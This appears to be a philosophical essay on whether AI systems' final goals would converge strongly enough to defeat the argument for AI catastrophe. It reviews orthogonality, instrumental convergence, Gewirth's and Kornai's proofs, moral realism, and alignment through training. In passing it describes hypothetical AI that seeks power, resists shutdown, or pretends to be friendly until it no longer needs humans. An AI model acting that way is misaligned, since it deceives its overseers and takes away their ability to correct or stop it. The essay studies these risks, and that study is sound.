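# How strong a convergence thesis must be to defeat the argument for AI catastrophe

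## The catastrophe argument and the claim that would block it

According to the catastrophe argument, developers may well build very capable AI systems with harmful goals, people may be unable to stop those systems, and humanity may therefore die out or permanently lose control of its future. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, traces part of this worry to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that we should at some stage expect machines to take control.

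One kind of reply to the argument is a convergence thesis, which is any claim that systems come to share a small set of final goals as they become more capable. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. If the shared goals were good for humans, more capable systems would be safer and the argument would fail.

Convergence theses vary widely in strength. One is that every perfectly rational being would recognise the same moral truths. Another is that training on human writing tends to give a system roughly human values. Either could be true and a catastrophe could still happen, because people may never build a perfectly rational being, and a tendency can have exceptions. How strong a thesis must be to defeat the catastrophe argument depends on exactly what that argument assumes.

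### The premises

Philosophers have divided the argument into premises in several ways. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use two. The first is that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every field, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, instead use the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity.

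Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises, all about the period up to 2070: (1) it will become feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power on a large scale, doing perhaps a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered; and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones hold, and arrived at roughly 5% for all six together. By May 2022 he had raised that to more than 10%.

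For judging convergence theses a shorter version is enough. Each premise assumes the ones above it.

1. Developers will build AI systems with dangerous capability, the level of ability at which a system with harmful goals could cause a catastrophe.
2. Some of these systems will have harmful final goals and will act on them. (A convergence thesis attacks this premise.)
3. Humans will fail to stop them.
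4. Humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future as a result.

The probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of the four premises. With invented figures of 80% for premise 1, 50% for premise 2, 40% for premise 3 and 100% for premise 4, the product is 16%. A convergence thesis that lowered premise 2 to 1% and left the others unchanged would lower the product to about 0.3%. In this sense, a thesis can "block" the argument without making catastrophe impossible.

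Premise 2 is only one place to attack the argument. Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive. In the first, science hits a barrier before AI becomes dangerous. In the second, humanity bans the research. In the third, called Alignment, the systems' goals keep them from destroying us. In the fourth, people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. A convergence thesis is a version of the Alignment story. Even if every convergence thesis were false, the other three stories could still be true, and so could a version of Alignment in which engineers instil good goals through hard work.

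Premise 2, like Carlsmith's fourth premise, is only about "some" systems. A convergence thesis could therefore describe the typical system correctly without refuting premise 2.

### Orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known statement about how intelligence relates to goals, and critics of the catastrophe argument usually target it. The thesis concerns only final goals, not instrumental goals, which a system pursues as a means to something else. For example, a system whose final goal is to make paperclips acquires steel as an instrumental goal, and would stop if it could make paperclips from something cheaper.

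In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls intelligence and final goals orthogonal, meaning that an agent's position on one scale doesn't fix its position on the other. A mind of almost any ability, high or low, could in principle have "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, not wisdom or sensitivity to moral reasons. He allows that a very simple mind might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and that a clever mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay clever for long, and the phrase "more or less" leaves room for such exceptions.

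The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents could exist. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system a chosen goal. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, more explicitly gives the thesis the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that...", ranging over all possible designs. On this reading, it implies nothing about what a researcher would want to build or would succeed in building. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a weak form, on which a paperclip-maximising agent is possible, from a strong form, on which such an agent need not be more complicated, inefficient or defective than the goal itself requires.

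### Instrumental convergence

Another of Bostrom's ideas, instrumental convergence, is easily confused with a convergence thesis because of its name. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it continues to exist, if it has more resources, and if nobody changes its goals. A system that reasons well about means therefore has some reason to pursue all three, whether it wants to make paperclips or cure cancer. Bostrom concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that most of the proposed examples are forms of power or contribute to it. A convergence thesis is about final goals. Two systems could agree on means while one wanted to save humanity and the other wanted to use humanity's atoms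 as raw material, so evidence for instrumental convergence doesn't show that final goals converge.

The claim bears on premise 2 because it widens the range of goals that count as harmful. A wish for more paperclips involves no hostility to anyone, but it becomes dangerous when the system can get more paperclips by taking control of what humans need. How far the range widens is in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help agents reach many different goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He says that the catastrophe argument requires the third claim and that the leading defences do not establish it. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would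 not rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Tarsney defends more of the original idea. He finds that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals, which limits what we can predict from instrumental convergence. But instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents premise 2 is about.

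How strong a convergence thesis must be depends on this dispute. If Thorstad is right, systems could share goals that include no concern for humans and still do humans no great harm, at least where the systems also have scruples or modest ambitions. But if the stronger claim holds, indifference to humans is dangerous, so the shared goals must include some concern for them.

### Refuting orthogonality without touching the argument

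Refuting Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is not enough to refute the catastrophe argument. The thesis that intelligence "can go with any goals" concerns only what is possible, and a worthwhile conclusion about risk needs a probability. Müller and Cannon's reconstruction can make such a refutation look sufficient, because orthogonality is its whole second premise.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good on the basis of evidence, gives the most useful treatment of the difference. It separates three claims that go under the one name:

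- Theoretical possibility: neither logic nor physics rules out almost any pairing of high intelligence with a motivation.
- Evidential likelihood: there is a substantial chance that the AI we get will in fact be unfriendly.
- Statistical independence: knowing how intelligent a system is gives almost no information about its motivations. Since only a sliver of all possible motivations is compatible with human existence, AI is then almost certain to be incompatible with it.

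The post's author objects that people defend the claim about possibility, which is easy to defend, and then draw conclusions that only a claim about likelihood or independence would support. The author ran two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options describing theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the author concedes that the wording and an early comment may have swayed the answers, but the polls do suggest that readers interpret the thesis in incompatible ways.

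Premise 2 is a claim about likelihood, so it does not follow from the claim about possibility. It also does not require independence. In the comments on the post, Steven Byrnes, who is pessimistic about AI, accepts something like independence across the space of all possible intelligent algorithms. He thinks it much less likely that an AI made by human programmers would have a randomly drawn goal, because programmers do not draw at random. So one can give up independence for the systems people build and still keep a high estimate for premise 2.

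The catastrophe argument can also survive without the possibility claim, at least in Bostrom's unrestricted form. Suppose somebody proved that no superintelligent system could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. The orthogonality thesis, read strictly, would need amending. But Premise 2 would lose only one harmful goal out of an enormous number, and the 50% in the invented figures above would still be about 50%.

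The same holds for some refutations that look more impressive. Yudkowsky's strong form would be false if an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake had to have some defect of self-reflection that made it less intelligent than an agent with better goals. This link between intelligence and values would help humans only if the defect kept the agent below dangerous capability or left it at the mercy of better-disposed rivals. Orthogonality could also be false in a way that makes the outlook worse. Yudkowsky reports, cautioning that he may be misquoting, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some significant probability to the idea that only certain goals can stay stable in a powerful system that reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them.

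Refuting the orthogonality thesis is not enough to defeat the catastrophe argument. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper points out that perception, learning and reasoning evolved in living things, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be right about organisms, but the catastrophe argument requires only enough separation for some capable systems to end up with harmful goals. And intelligence shaped by an organism's own survival needs may come with values that are bad for its neighbours.

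If no harmful final goal could be combined with dangerous capability, orthogonality and premise 2 would both be false. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that Bostrom's thesis may be stronger than the risk argument requires, which is only that a superintelligence could have bad goals. A critic has to defeat that weaker claim, so showing that some goals are impossible is not enough.

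### Blocking the argument while orthogonality stands

The catastrophe argument can also fail even if Bostrom's thesis is entirely true. A commenter on the forum post borrows an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that cars could in principle have any goals, but this has almost no bearing on the goals actual cars will have. The post describes ways the same might be true of AI. Building a system with human-compatible motives might turn out to be about as easy as building any other kind, and since the great majority of developers want such motives, most advanced systems would have them, even though paperclip maximisers would still be possible.

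Dung considers a view on which moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other, so that a superintelligence would very likely, though not necessarily, have morally appropriate goals. He says this view is strictly compatible with orthogonality but, if true, would still undermine the argument for existential risk. He rejects the inference from moral learning to moral goals because moral understanding need not bring moral motivation.

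In Tarsney's outline of the argument, the orthogonality thesis shows only that high intelligence does not guarantee that a system cares about human welfare. How likely a system is to lack that concern depends on a separate premise, the difficulty of aligning AI with the values we want. From the two together, Tarsney concludes modestly that before deployment we should not be extremely confident that a system lacks the undesirable tendencies agents have by default. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise state the "Problem of Power-Seeking" as a claim about what advanced systems are likely to do under certain assumptions. Someone who wants to block such arguments therefore has to lower the probability that advanced systems will have these tendencies.

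### Sufficient convergence

What would change it enough? The following claim would, and "sufficient convergence" is a convenient name for it:

*Nearly all the AI systems that people actually build have, by the time they reach dangerous capability, final goals that guide their actions and under which humans survive.*

Here, humans "survive" under a set of goals only if they live on and keep control of their future, because the catastrophe argument covers permanent disempowerment as well as death. This is a stricter standard than that of Cappelen and colleagues, who count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, but not a future in which AI systems hold political control and leave people free in their personal lives.

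No part of the sentence is decoration. Leave any of its conditions out, and the argument comes back in.

| Condition left out | What could then happen |
|---|---|
| "nearly all" | Ninety-nine systems in a hundred protect humans, and the hundredth kills them. |
| "that people actually build" | Every perfectly rational agent would care about humans, and companies build agents that are not perfectly rational. |
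| "by the time they reach dangerous capability" | A system would turn benevolent at ten times human ability, and it wipes out humanity at twice human ability. |
| "final" | A system treats people well for as long as it needs them. |
| "guide their actions" | A system judges that killing is wrong, and kills. |
| "under which humans survive" | All systems come to share one goal, and it has no place for humans. |

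These conditions give four tests for any convergence thesis. The first is coverage, which is whether the thesis applies to the systems people build and how many exceptions it allows. "Nearly all" is weaker than the version of convergence that the philosopher Stuart Armstrong set out to refute, on which all human-designed superintelligences would share a small set of goals. A thesis with a few exceptions can still block the catastrophe argument, because an exceptional system may be weak, or people and other systems may stop it. "Most" would be too weak, because if the world had a thousand dangerous systems, 499 of them could still be harmful.

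The next test is whether the thesis applies to what systems do or only to what they judge. The table's case of a system that judges killing wrong but kills resembles one of Dung's, in which a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns all humans into paperclips. The word "final" is also part of this test, because good conduct alone does not show that a system has the right ends. Yudkowsky lists pretending to be nice "for now" among the strategies open to a clever paperclip maximiser.

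Many convergence theses are about superintelligence, but catastrophe may come before superintelligence does. Dung thinks it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity if it were superior in only some strategically important domains. Cappelen and colleagues describe a route to catastrophe through sheer numbers, with millions of human-level systems in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons. A thesis that AIs will have the right values once they are superintelligent does not cover these earlier systems.

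The last test is survival, and defenders of convergence on moral truth are the most likely to overlook it. Müller and Cannon write that an ethical superintelligence would pose no existential risk unless ending the human species were the most ethical course, in which case we should probably not call it a risk. Dung makes a similar exception in a footnote and adds that we probably ought not to resist in that case. These exceptions may be right about what we should want, but they don't help a convergence thesis block an argument whose conclusion is that humanity dies out or loses control of its future, because morally correct values might not keep humans alive.

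Sufficient convergence, as defined, could be true because of deep facts about rationality or because of how companies happen to train their systems. The reason still matters in practice. If values converge only because developers work hard to make them converge, the convergence is no reason for developers to work less hard.

A thesis also has to pass all four tests, which is less likely than passing any one of them. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test, given that it has passed the earlier ones, its chance of passing all four is about 41%.

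## The convergence theses on offer

Whether a convergence thesis passes the four tests depends on the reason for expecting values to converge. Some philosophers think that reason alone forces every agent to respect every other agent. Others think that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and want to act on them. On a more psychological view, moral learning and general learning depend on each other, so a system can't become very good at one while staying bad at the other. Some people expect convergence because developers train their systems on the same human writings and want harmless products.

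### Reason alone

The most ambitious of these views comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that an agent contradicts itself if it denies that other agents have rights. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) applied the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant artificial agents at least as autonomous and rational as humans.

Kornai wanted the kind of guarantee that mathematics gives. Nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, so we know in advance that no AGI will do it, whatever its goals or programming. If Gewirth's argument is a proof, we know in the same way that no AGI can consistently deny the rights of others. Kornai thought nothing weaker would do. He estimated that safety requires at most one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, while the best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits, so he gave up on physical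 safeguards. He didn't trust long mathematical proofs either. He estimated an error rate of at least one per million papers, based on three errors that had long gone unnoticed among at most three million papers in mathematics and physics. He concluded that the argument should be simple and that a computer should check it.

Gewirth's argument runs in the first person and begins with an agent that has a purpose but no moral beliefs. In Kornai's outline, its main steps are:

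1. I do something voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, by my own definition of "good".
3. To act for any purpose at all, I need freedom and well-being.
4. So my freedom and well-being are goods that I must have.
5. So I have a right to my freedom and well-being (though perhaps nobody else has a right to theirs).
6. Other agents with purposes have a right to their freedom and well-being.
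7. So every agent with purposes has this right.

A right here is a claim on others, so if I have a right to my freedom, other agents have a duty not to take it away. Gewirth calls the resulting rule the principle of generic consistency. It requires each agent to respect the freedom and well-being of those it affects as well as its own.

The argument is attractive because the people it is meant to reassure already accept most of steps 1 to 4. As Kornai points out, freedom and well-being are among the means we should expect agents to seek, given Bostrom's instrumental convergence. Gewirth makes the stronger claim that no purposive action is possible without them. He also adds the inference from needs to rights.

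Critics can object that an agent may recognise what it needs without claiming a right to it. A paperclip maximiser can regard its own freedom as indispensable, and do everything possible to protect it, without thinking that anyone has a duty to leave it alone. It can even admit that humans need their freedom just as much. It follows only that humans have as good a reason to defend themselves as it has to attack them. Similarly, a chess player can accept that his opponent has every reason to try to win, and still try to stop him without contradicting himself.

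Gewirth replies that the agent can't stop there. If it thinks that it must have its freedom and well-being, it can't also accept that others may take them away, so it must hold that others ought not to do so. (The chess player doesn't need to think this, because he can lose and still be an agent.) The agent then needs a ground for its demand, and the only one the argument has supplied is that it is an agent with purposes, which is also true of humans. If the AI offers another ground, such as its superior intelligence, it has to accept that it would have no right to its freedom if it were less intelligent, although it would need its freedom just as much.

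Once an agent claims a right because it is an agent, it is hard to see how it could deny that right to other agents. But it is doubtful that an agent has to claim a right at all. A paperclip maximiser that resists being switched off may think only that switching it off would lead to fewer paperclips. Gewirth therefore has to show that it is inconsistent for an agent to fight for its freedom without thinking that anyone owes it that freedom.

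Kornai claims only that if a formal proof of Gewirth's thesis can be found, it will bind any AGI that can follow it. He does not say that Gewirth succeeded, and he quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who thinks the thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the remaining task is to find the mistake. Another critic, E. J. Bond, objects that Gewirth turns wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai welcomes this, because he thinks that if wickedness is incompetence, the more competent AGIs will restrain the less competent ones. The length of Gewirth's argument is a problem for Kornai, who distrusts long proofs. The full version takes 380 pages, and even a skeletal one takes 60.

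The argument leaves out a lot. Kornai doubts that Gewirth could have persuaded Attila the Hun, who was intelligent and purposeful. The argument also doesn't apply to a system that has not voluntarily selected its goal, because such a system counts as an instrument. Kornai expects the main threat to come from semi-autonomous systems.

The values that AGIs would reach are also thin. Kornai compares them to the medical rule "first, do no harm" and accepts that they won't include everything people value. An AGI might not recognise humans as agents with purposes, much as people who thought goldfish had three-second memories saw no reason to value their well-being. It might also notice that it is contradicting itself and carry on, as people often do. As a remedy, Kornai suggests a further theorem, that no system of logic can prove more than the one used for Gewirth's argument unless it also yields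 Gewirth's principle. AGIs that accept the principle would then have a competitive advantage over those that don't. He calls these remarks speculative.

### Moral knowledge

A more familiar argument for convergence relies on moral truth. If some acts are wrong, a sufficiently intelligent system should find out which ones, and it may want to avoid them. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) used this idea to test the account of AI goals developed by Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. According to Dung, Häggström found that three views together imply that a superintelligence would be moral. They are moral realism (some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them), the rejection of moral scepticism (we can know such truths), and motivational internalism (sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation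 to do it).

With the unstated premises filled in, the argument is:

1. There are truths, independent of anyone's opinion, about what a superintelligence morally ought to do.
2. It is possible to know these truths.
3. If it is possible to know them, a superintelligence knows them.
4. An agent that knows it ought to do something sincerely judges that it ought to do it.
5. Necessarily, an agent that sincerely judges that it ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
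6. Therefore, a superintelligence has some motivation to do whatever it morally ought to do.

The argument is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts premises 1 to 5 has to accept the conclusion. The conclusion is about motivation, though, and a person can feel moved to keep a promise and still break it. To reach a conclusion about conduct, the argument needs two more lines:

7. In a superintelligence, moral motivation outweighs any motivation against it.
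8. Therefore, a superintelligence does what it morally ought to do, as far as it can.

Each premise has some support. People who approved of slavery seem to have been mistaken, and not just to have had different tastes, which is some reason to believe in moral truths. We also seem to know a few of them, such as that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. If some can know more about ethics than others, a superintelligence should know more than we do, as it would in other fields. Premise 5 is supported by the fact that when someone says eating meat is wrong and then eats it without reluctance, we suspect that he doesn't mean it.

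Premise 7 is harder to support, but one could start with Kant. As Müller and Cannon describe his view, greater rationality brings better moral motivation as well as better moral insight. Hume denied this because he thought beliefs alone can't move anyone to act.

The thesis predicts convergence because there is only one set of moral truths to find. Two superintelligent systems could start with different goals, learn these truths, and end up wanting the same things, just as two astronomers with different telescopes should arrive at the same distance to the moon. The prediction doesn't depend on what the systems' developers intended, which makes it stronger than any thesis about training.

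Häggström treats moral realism as only one of four challenges to Bostrom's picture. The others are self-referential contradictions, an objection from the physicist Max Tegmark, and the messiness of human motivation. He judges all four "far from conclusive" and concludes only that we should be cautious about predictions based on the picture. Dung rejects the argument from moral knowledge because internalism concerns only what counts as a sincere moral judgment.

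The argument covers only superintelligent systems, and it doesn't specify how much intelligence or time it takes to discover the moral truths. It also leaves open what morality requires. A utilitarian who accepts all the premises will expect a superintelligence to maximise well-being, while a Kantian will expect it to respect persons, and these two systems could treat humanity quite differently.

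### Entanglement

The argument from moral knowledge allows for a system that becomes highly intelligent before it becomes moral. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that intelligence and moral sensitivity may instead grow together. In a 2020 paper that Dung quotes, he considers whether there is a "root connection" between learning to respond to what matters for knowledge and learning to respond to what matters for ethics. If there is, moral sensitivity could be a deep feature of any AI with high general intelligence, and engineers could not easily remove it without seriously damaging the system's other abilities.

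The idea is plausible for intelligence that has to deal with people. To predict what her brother will do, a child has to learn what he wants, what hurts him and what he thinks is unfair. She needs to know the same things to treat him well. An AI that negotiates contracts or runs a hospital would need the same kind of knowledge on a much larger scale.

Railton supports the connection partly with research on psychopaths, who show cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. This evidence is about human brains, and it applies to AI only if AI systems learn in a similarly connected way. There is a little evidence on AI itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, cites studies suggesting that language models get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. Railton's claim is only about what happens by default.

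Müller and Cannon reach a related view by asking what "intelligence" means in the catastrophe argument. Bostrom means skill at finding means to ends, which they call instrumental intelligence. A system that could take control of the world would need general intelligence, which they think includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general has to keep working out which battles are worth fighting.

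Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary Go program that is superhumanly good at reaching its goal. To be dangerous, the program must be able to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it couldn't then also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. A program that knows nothing beyond the board can't have any of these thoughts, so it isn't dangerous. They doubt that any kind of intelligence is general enough to have the dangerous thoughts but too limited to have the ethical ones.

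A defender of the catastrophe argument could reply that intelligent systems can't reflect on their goals, that they can but don't, that they reflect without ever revising anything, or that they revise their goals but don't act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon answer that humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. That is true, but some people hardly ever reflect on their goals, and those who do often reach opposite conclusions. So the human case shows that an intelligent being can revise its goals, but not that all intelligent beings will, or that they will end up with the same ones.

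For this reason, Müller and Cannon's view becomes a convergence thesis only if we also assume that reflection leads different systems to similar goals. Someone who believes in moral truth could make that assumption, on the grounds that some goals really are better than others and careful thinkers tend to find them. Müller and Cannon themselves conclude only that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from AI, and add that they may be wrong. Häggström replied that the standard argument was still "very much alive and kicking".

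In August 2026, Heylighen offered a biological version of the thesis in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". Natural selection has given animals internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. These mechanisms also filter what an animal notices.

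Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs such a filter, because no system can examine all its options. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers to a question. AI researchers call the difficulty of finding what is relevant the frame problem. Heylighen says organisms solve it with a wide variety of values that pick out what deserves attention. A system that judged every option only by its effect on the number of paperclips would have no such filter and would never finish its calculations.

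Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because chess programs handle those 10⁸⁸ sequences very well using methods that serve only to win. He answers that rules of thumb for one kind of problem don't obviously carry over to the open-ended world. That may be true, but a filter that picks out what is relevant to a goal need not pick out what is good for people, since the goal itself may be harmful.

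Heylighen also doesn't believe that AI systems have evolved values. They don't have to keep themselves alive, so he thinks they have only "acquired preferences", which they get from people. His confidence that they will behave well therefore depends on how people train them.

### Training

"Alignment by default" often refers to the idea that ordinary training methods will produce systems with acceptable values, without a major breakthrough in safety research. Heylighen gives a recent argument for it. A large language model learns by predicting the next words in billions of human-written texts. Writers usually want their readers' approval, so most of these texts condemn murder and theft and recommend better ways to get things done. A model that predicts them well will complete the phrase "Killing innocent people is" with a word like "evil", and almost never with "OK".

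Developers then train the model on human feedback, which strengthens the kinds of answers people like. In the market, people select further by keeping the products they find useful and abandoning the rest. Heylighen thinks humans seek power because they evolved, like other animals, to compete for resources. He argues that AI systems have instead had to please their users, which makes them the opposite of selfish.

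On this account, human values influence every step of a model's reasoning, including its choice of means. Heylighen imagines asking a very capable model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. Even if the model discovered how to turn living tissue into paperclips, he says, it would never suggest using people, because nothing it has learned would make that a plausible next step. The one exception he allows is if it has read the commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

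The exception is larger than that, because people also write crime novels, war propaganda and instructions for making bombs, and in some contexts the harmful continuation is the plausible one. Heylighen accepts part of this. He wants developers to train models to refuse criminal requests and admits that users may find ways around the refusals. He also reports that chatbots trained to please have reinforced some users' paranoid or suicidal thinking. Training and the market both reward a system for satisfying users, which only partly overlaps with being harmless.

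Heylighen also claims that language models have no goals of their own and take all their goals from users. This is easy to confuse with convergence. If he is right, premise 2 of the catastrophe argument fails for a different reason, because a system with no final goals has no harmful ones. But the system's behaviour would then depend partly on what its users want, and users don't all want the same things.

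Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, developed a more qualified version of the training thesis in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He starts from an argument by another researcher, Richard Loosemore. Loosemore argues that if an AI told to maximise human happiness put everyone on a dopamine drip, it would be disregarding almost everything it knew about what its programmers meant. On his view, an AI with that habit would also have written a sonnet when asked to move a red block, so the programmers would have noticed the problem long before it became dangerous.

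Goertzel admits he doesn't fully follow Loosemore's reasoning, so he proposes two theses of his own. Both are weaker than a denial of orthogonality because they concern only systems that people have brought up in a certain way.

He calls one of them the Value Learning Thesis. It applies to a system that grows from below human intelligence to the human level while people teach it human values, thoroughly and consistently, through real interactions with it. The system must also have little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. Goertzel thinks such a system will very likely act on human values once it reaches the human level, because having these values is easier than faking them. Human values form a complicated web, and a system that only pretended to have them would need to keep track of both the pretence and its real aims. Liars have the same difficulty, and people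 who live in a foreign culture often end up adopting it sincerely.

This reasoning depends on the condition about computing power, because a system with plenty to spare could pretend. Goertzel also concedes that the thesis may hold for some designs more than others. He sets aside systems that rely purely on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward, because he considers them too inefficient to learn complex human values. As Dung notes, however, developers use reinforcement learning as a later stage in training commercial language models, so the thesis would have to hold for systems trained partly by this method.

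Goertzel's Value Evolution Thesis concerns a system that already has human values and goes on to improve itself. It assumes that the system studies each change before making it, undoes changes that turn out badly, and believes that what matters about a mind doesn't depend on the material it runs on. Goertzel predicts that the range of minds it might become will closely resemble the range that humans would become if they improved themselves in the same way. He expects both processes to end in values radically different from ours, which doesn't worry him because he thinks people a thousand years from now would find our values archaic anyway.

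Goertzel sees two ways this thesis could fail. The material might matter after all, in which case humans and AI systems would change in different directions. Or small initial differences between them might grow into large ones. He doubts that the second problem would be worse between humans and AI systems than it already is between humans with moderately different values.

### How the theses conflict

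Some of these theses predict convergence on different values, so we can't simply add them together and conclude that convergence is likely. If a superintelligence knows the moral truth and acts on it, it will keep the values it learned from human writings only where those values are correct. Human authors disagree about how we should treat animals, for instance, so if there is a truth about this, many of them are wrong.

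Reflection creates a similar problem for training. A system that can question its goals, as Müller and Cannon expect, can also question the goals that people taught it. If reflection might lead a paperclip maximiser to give up its goal, it might also lead a friendly system to stop being friendly. Someone who relies on both theses has to explain why reflection would change bad goals but not good ones.

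The table gives each claim as its defenders make it, or as others report it.

| Claim | Systems it covers | When the values take hold | Values reached | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason requires respect for all agents (Gewirth; Kornai) | Agents with purposes that can follow the argument | Once they can follow it | Respect for every agent's freedom and well-being | Whether the proof works, and whether AI systems would count humans as agents |
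| Moral knowledge motivates (Häggström) | Superintelligent systems | Once they know the moral truths | Whatever morality requires | What morality requires, and how strong the motivation is |
| Moral and general learning depend on each other (Railton) | Systems with high general intelligence, by default | While general ability develops | Sensitivity to what matters ethically | How much sensitivity a given level of intelligence brings |
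| General intelligence includes reflection on goals (Müller and Cannon) | Generally intelligent systems | Once they can reflect on their goals | Not specified | Whether different systems would reach the same goals |
| Evolved intelligence is value-laden (*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*) | Living organisms | Over the course of evolution | Values that serve survival, growth and reproduction | Whether the values an AI needs to find what is relevant must include ethical ones |
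| Language models absorb human values (*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*) | Large language models | During training | Conventional human ethics, drawn from many conflicting perspectives | What happens when the context makes a harmful answer plausible |
| Value Learning Thesis (Goertzel, IEET) | Systems that people teach thoroughly and that have little spare computing power | By the time they reach human-level intelligence | Some variety of human values | Which variety, and for which designs the thesis holds |
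| Value Evolution Thesis (Goertzel, IEET) | Systems that already have human values and improve themselves cautiously | During self-improvement beyond the human level | Values like those that self-improving humans would reach | What those values would be |

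## Which systems it must cover and how many exceptions it can allow

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), separates two ways in which Bostrom's orthogonality thesis could fail for superintelligent systems. Incompleteness is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. Convergence is the claim that all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of goals humans have today. Incompleteness is enough to refute orthogonality, but Armstrong thinks the debate is often about Convergence.

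An intermediate thesis would defeat the catastrophe argument. A thousand systems could have a thousand different final goals, and premise 2 would still be false if humans survived under all of them. So a thesis passes the coverage test if it implies that nearly all systems will lack harmful goals, however much their goals differ otherwise. Such a thesis is a kind of Incompleteness, but the goals it rules out must be the harmful ones.

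### Armstrong's five requirements

Armstrong considers Convergence very unlikely because of how much would have to be true at once. For the vast majority of goals G:

1. A superintelligence with goal G is possible.
2. Some entity with goal G is able to build a superintelligence.
3. Whenever such an entity tries to build a superintelligence with goal G, it fails, and the system ends up with another goal.
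4. It fails even if it knows about the convergence and deliberately tries to avoid it.
5. If it tries to become superintelligent by improving itself, it can't do so and keep goal G.

The first two are conclusions Armstrong reaches earlier in the paper, and a defender of convergence could reject them. She could say, for example, that a superintelligence with a harmful goal is impossible. Armstrong answers that this would be an extraordinary claim, because it would mean that a society that badly wanted such a system, and had a million years and huge resources, could never design one.

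The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet. Designers with immoral goals would not want their AI to become moral, so they would program it not to care about morality and do all they could to keep it that way. Anyone who accepts Convergence has to believe that all of this would fail. Armstrong also thinks the thesis owes much of its appeal to its wording. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all very efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

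### Accidents

Armstrong's standard is stricter than necessary to block an argument about accidents. In that argument, developers want a harmless system and build a harmful one by mistake. Nobody is trying to avoid convergence, so it doesn't matter whether someone could. Similarly, a plane can be very safe for its passengers even though the pilot could crash it on purpose. Most of the goals in Armstrong's list don't matter either, because no developer has them or wants to give them to a machine.

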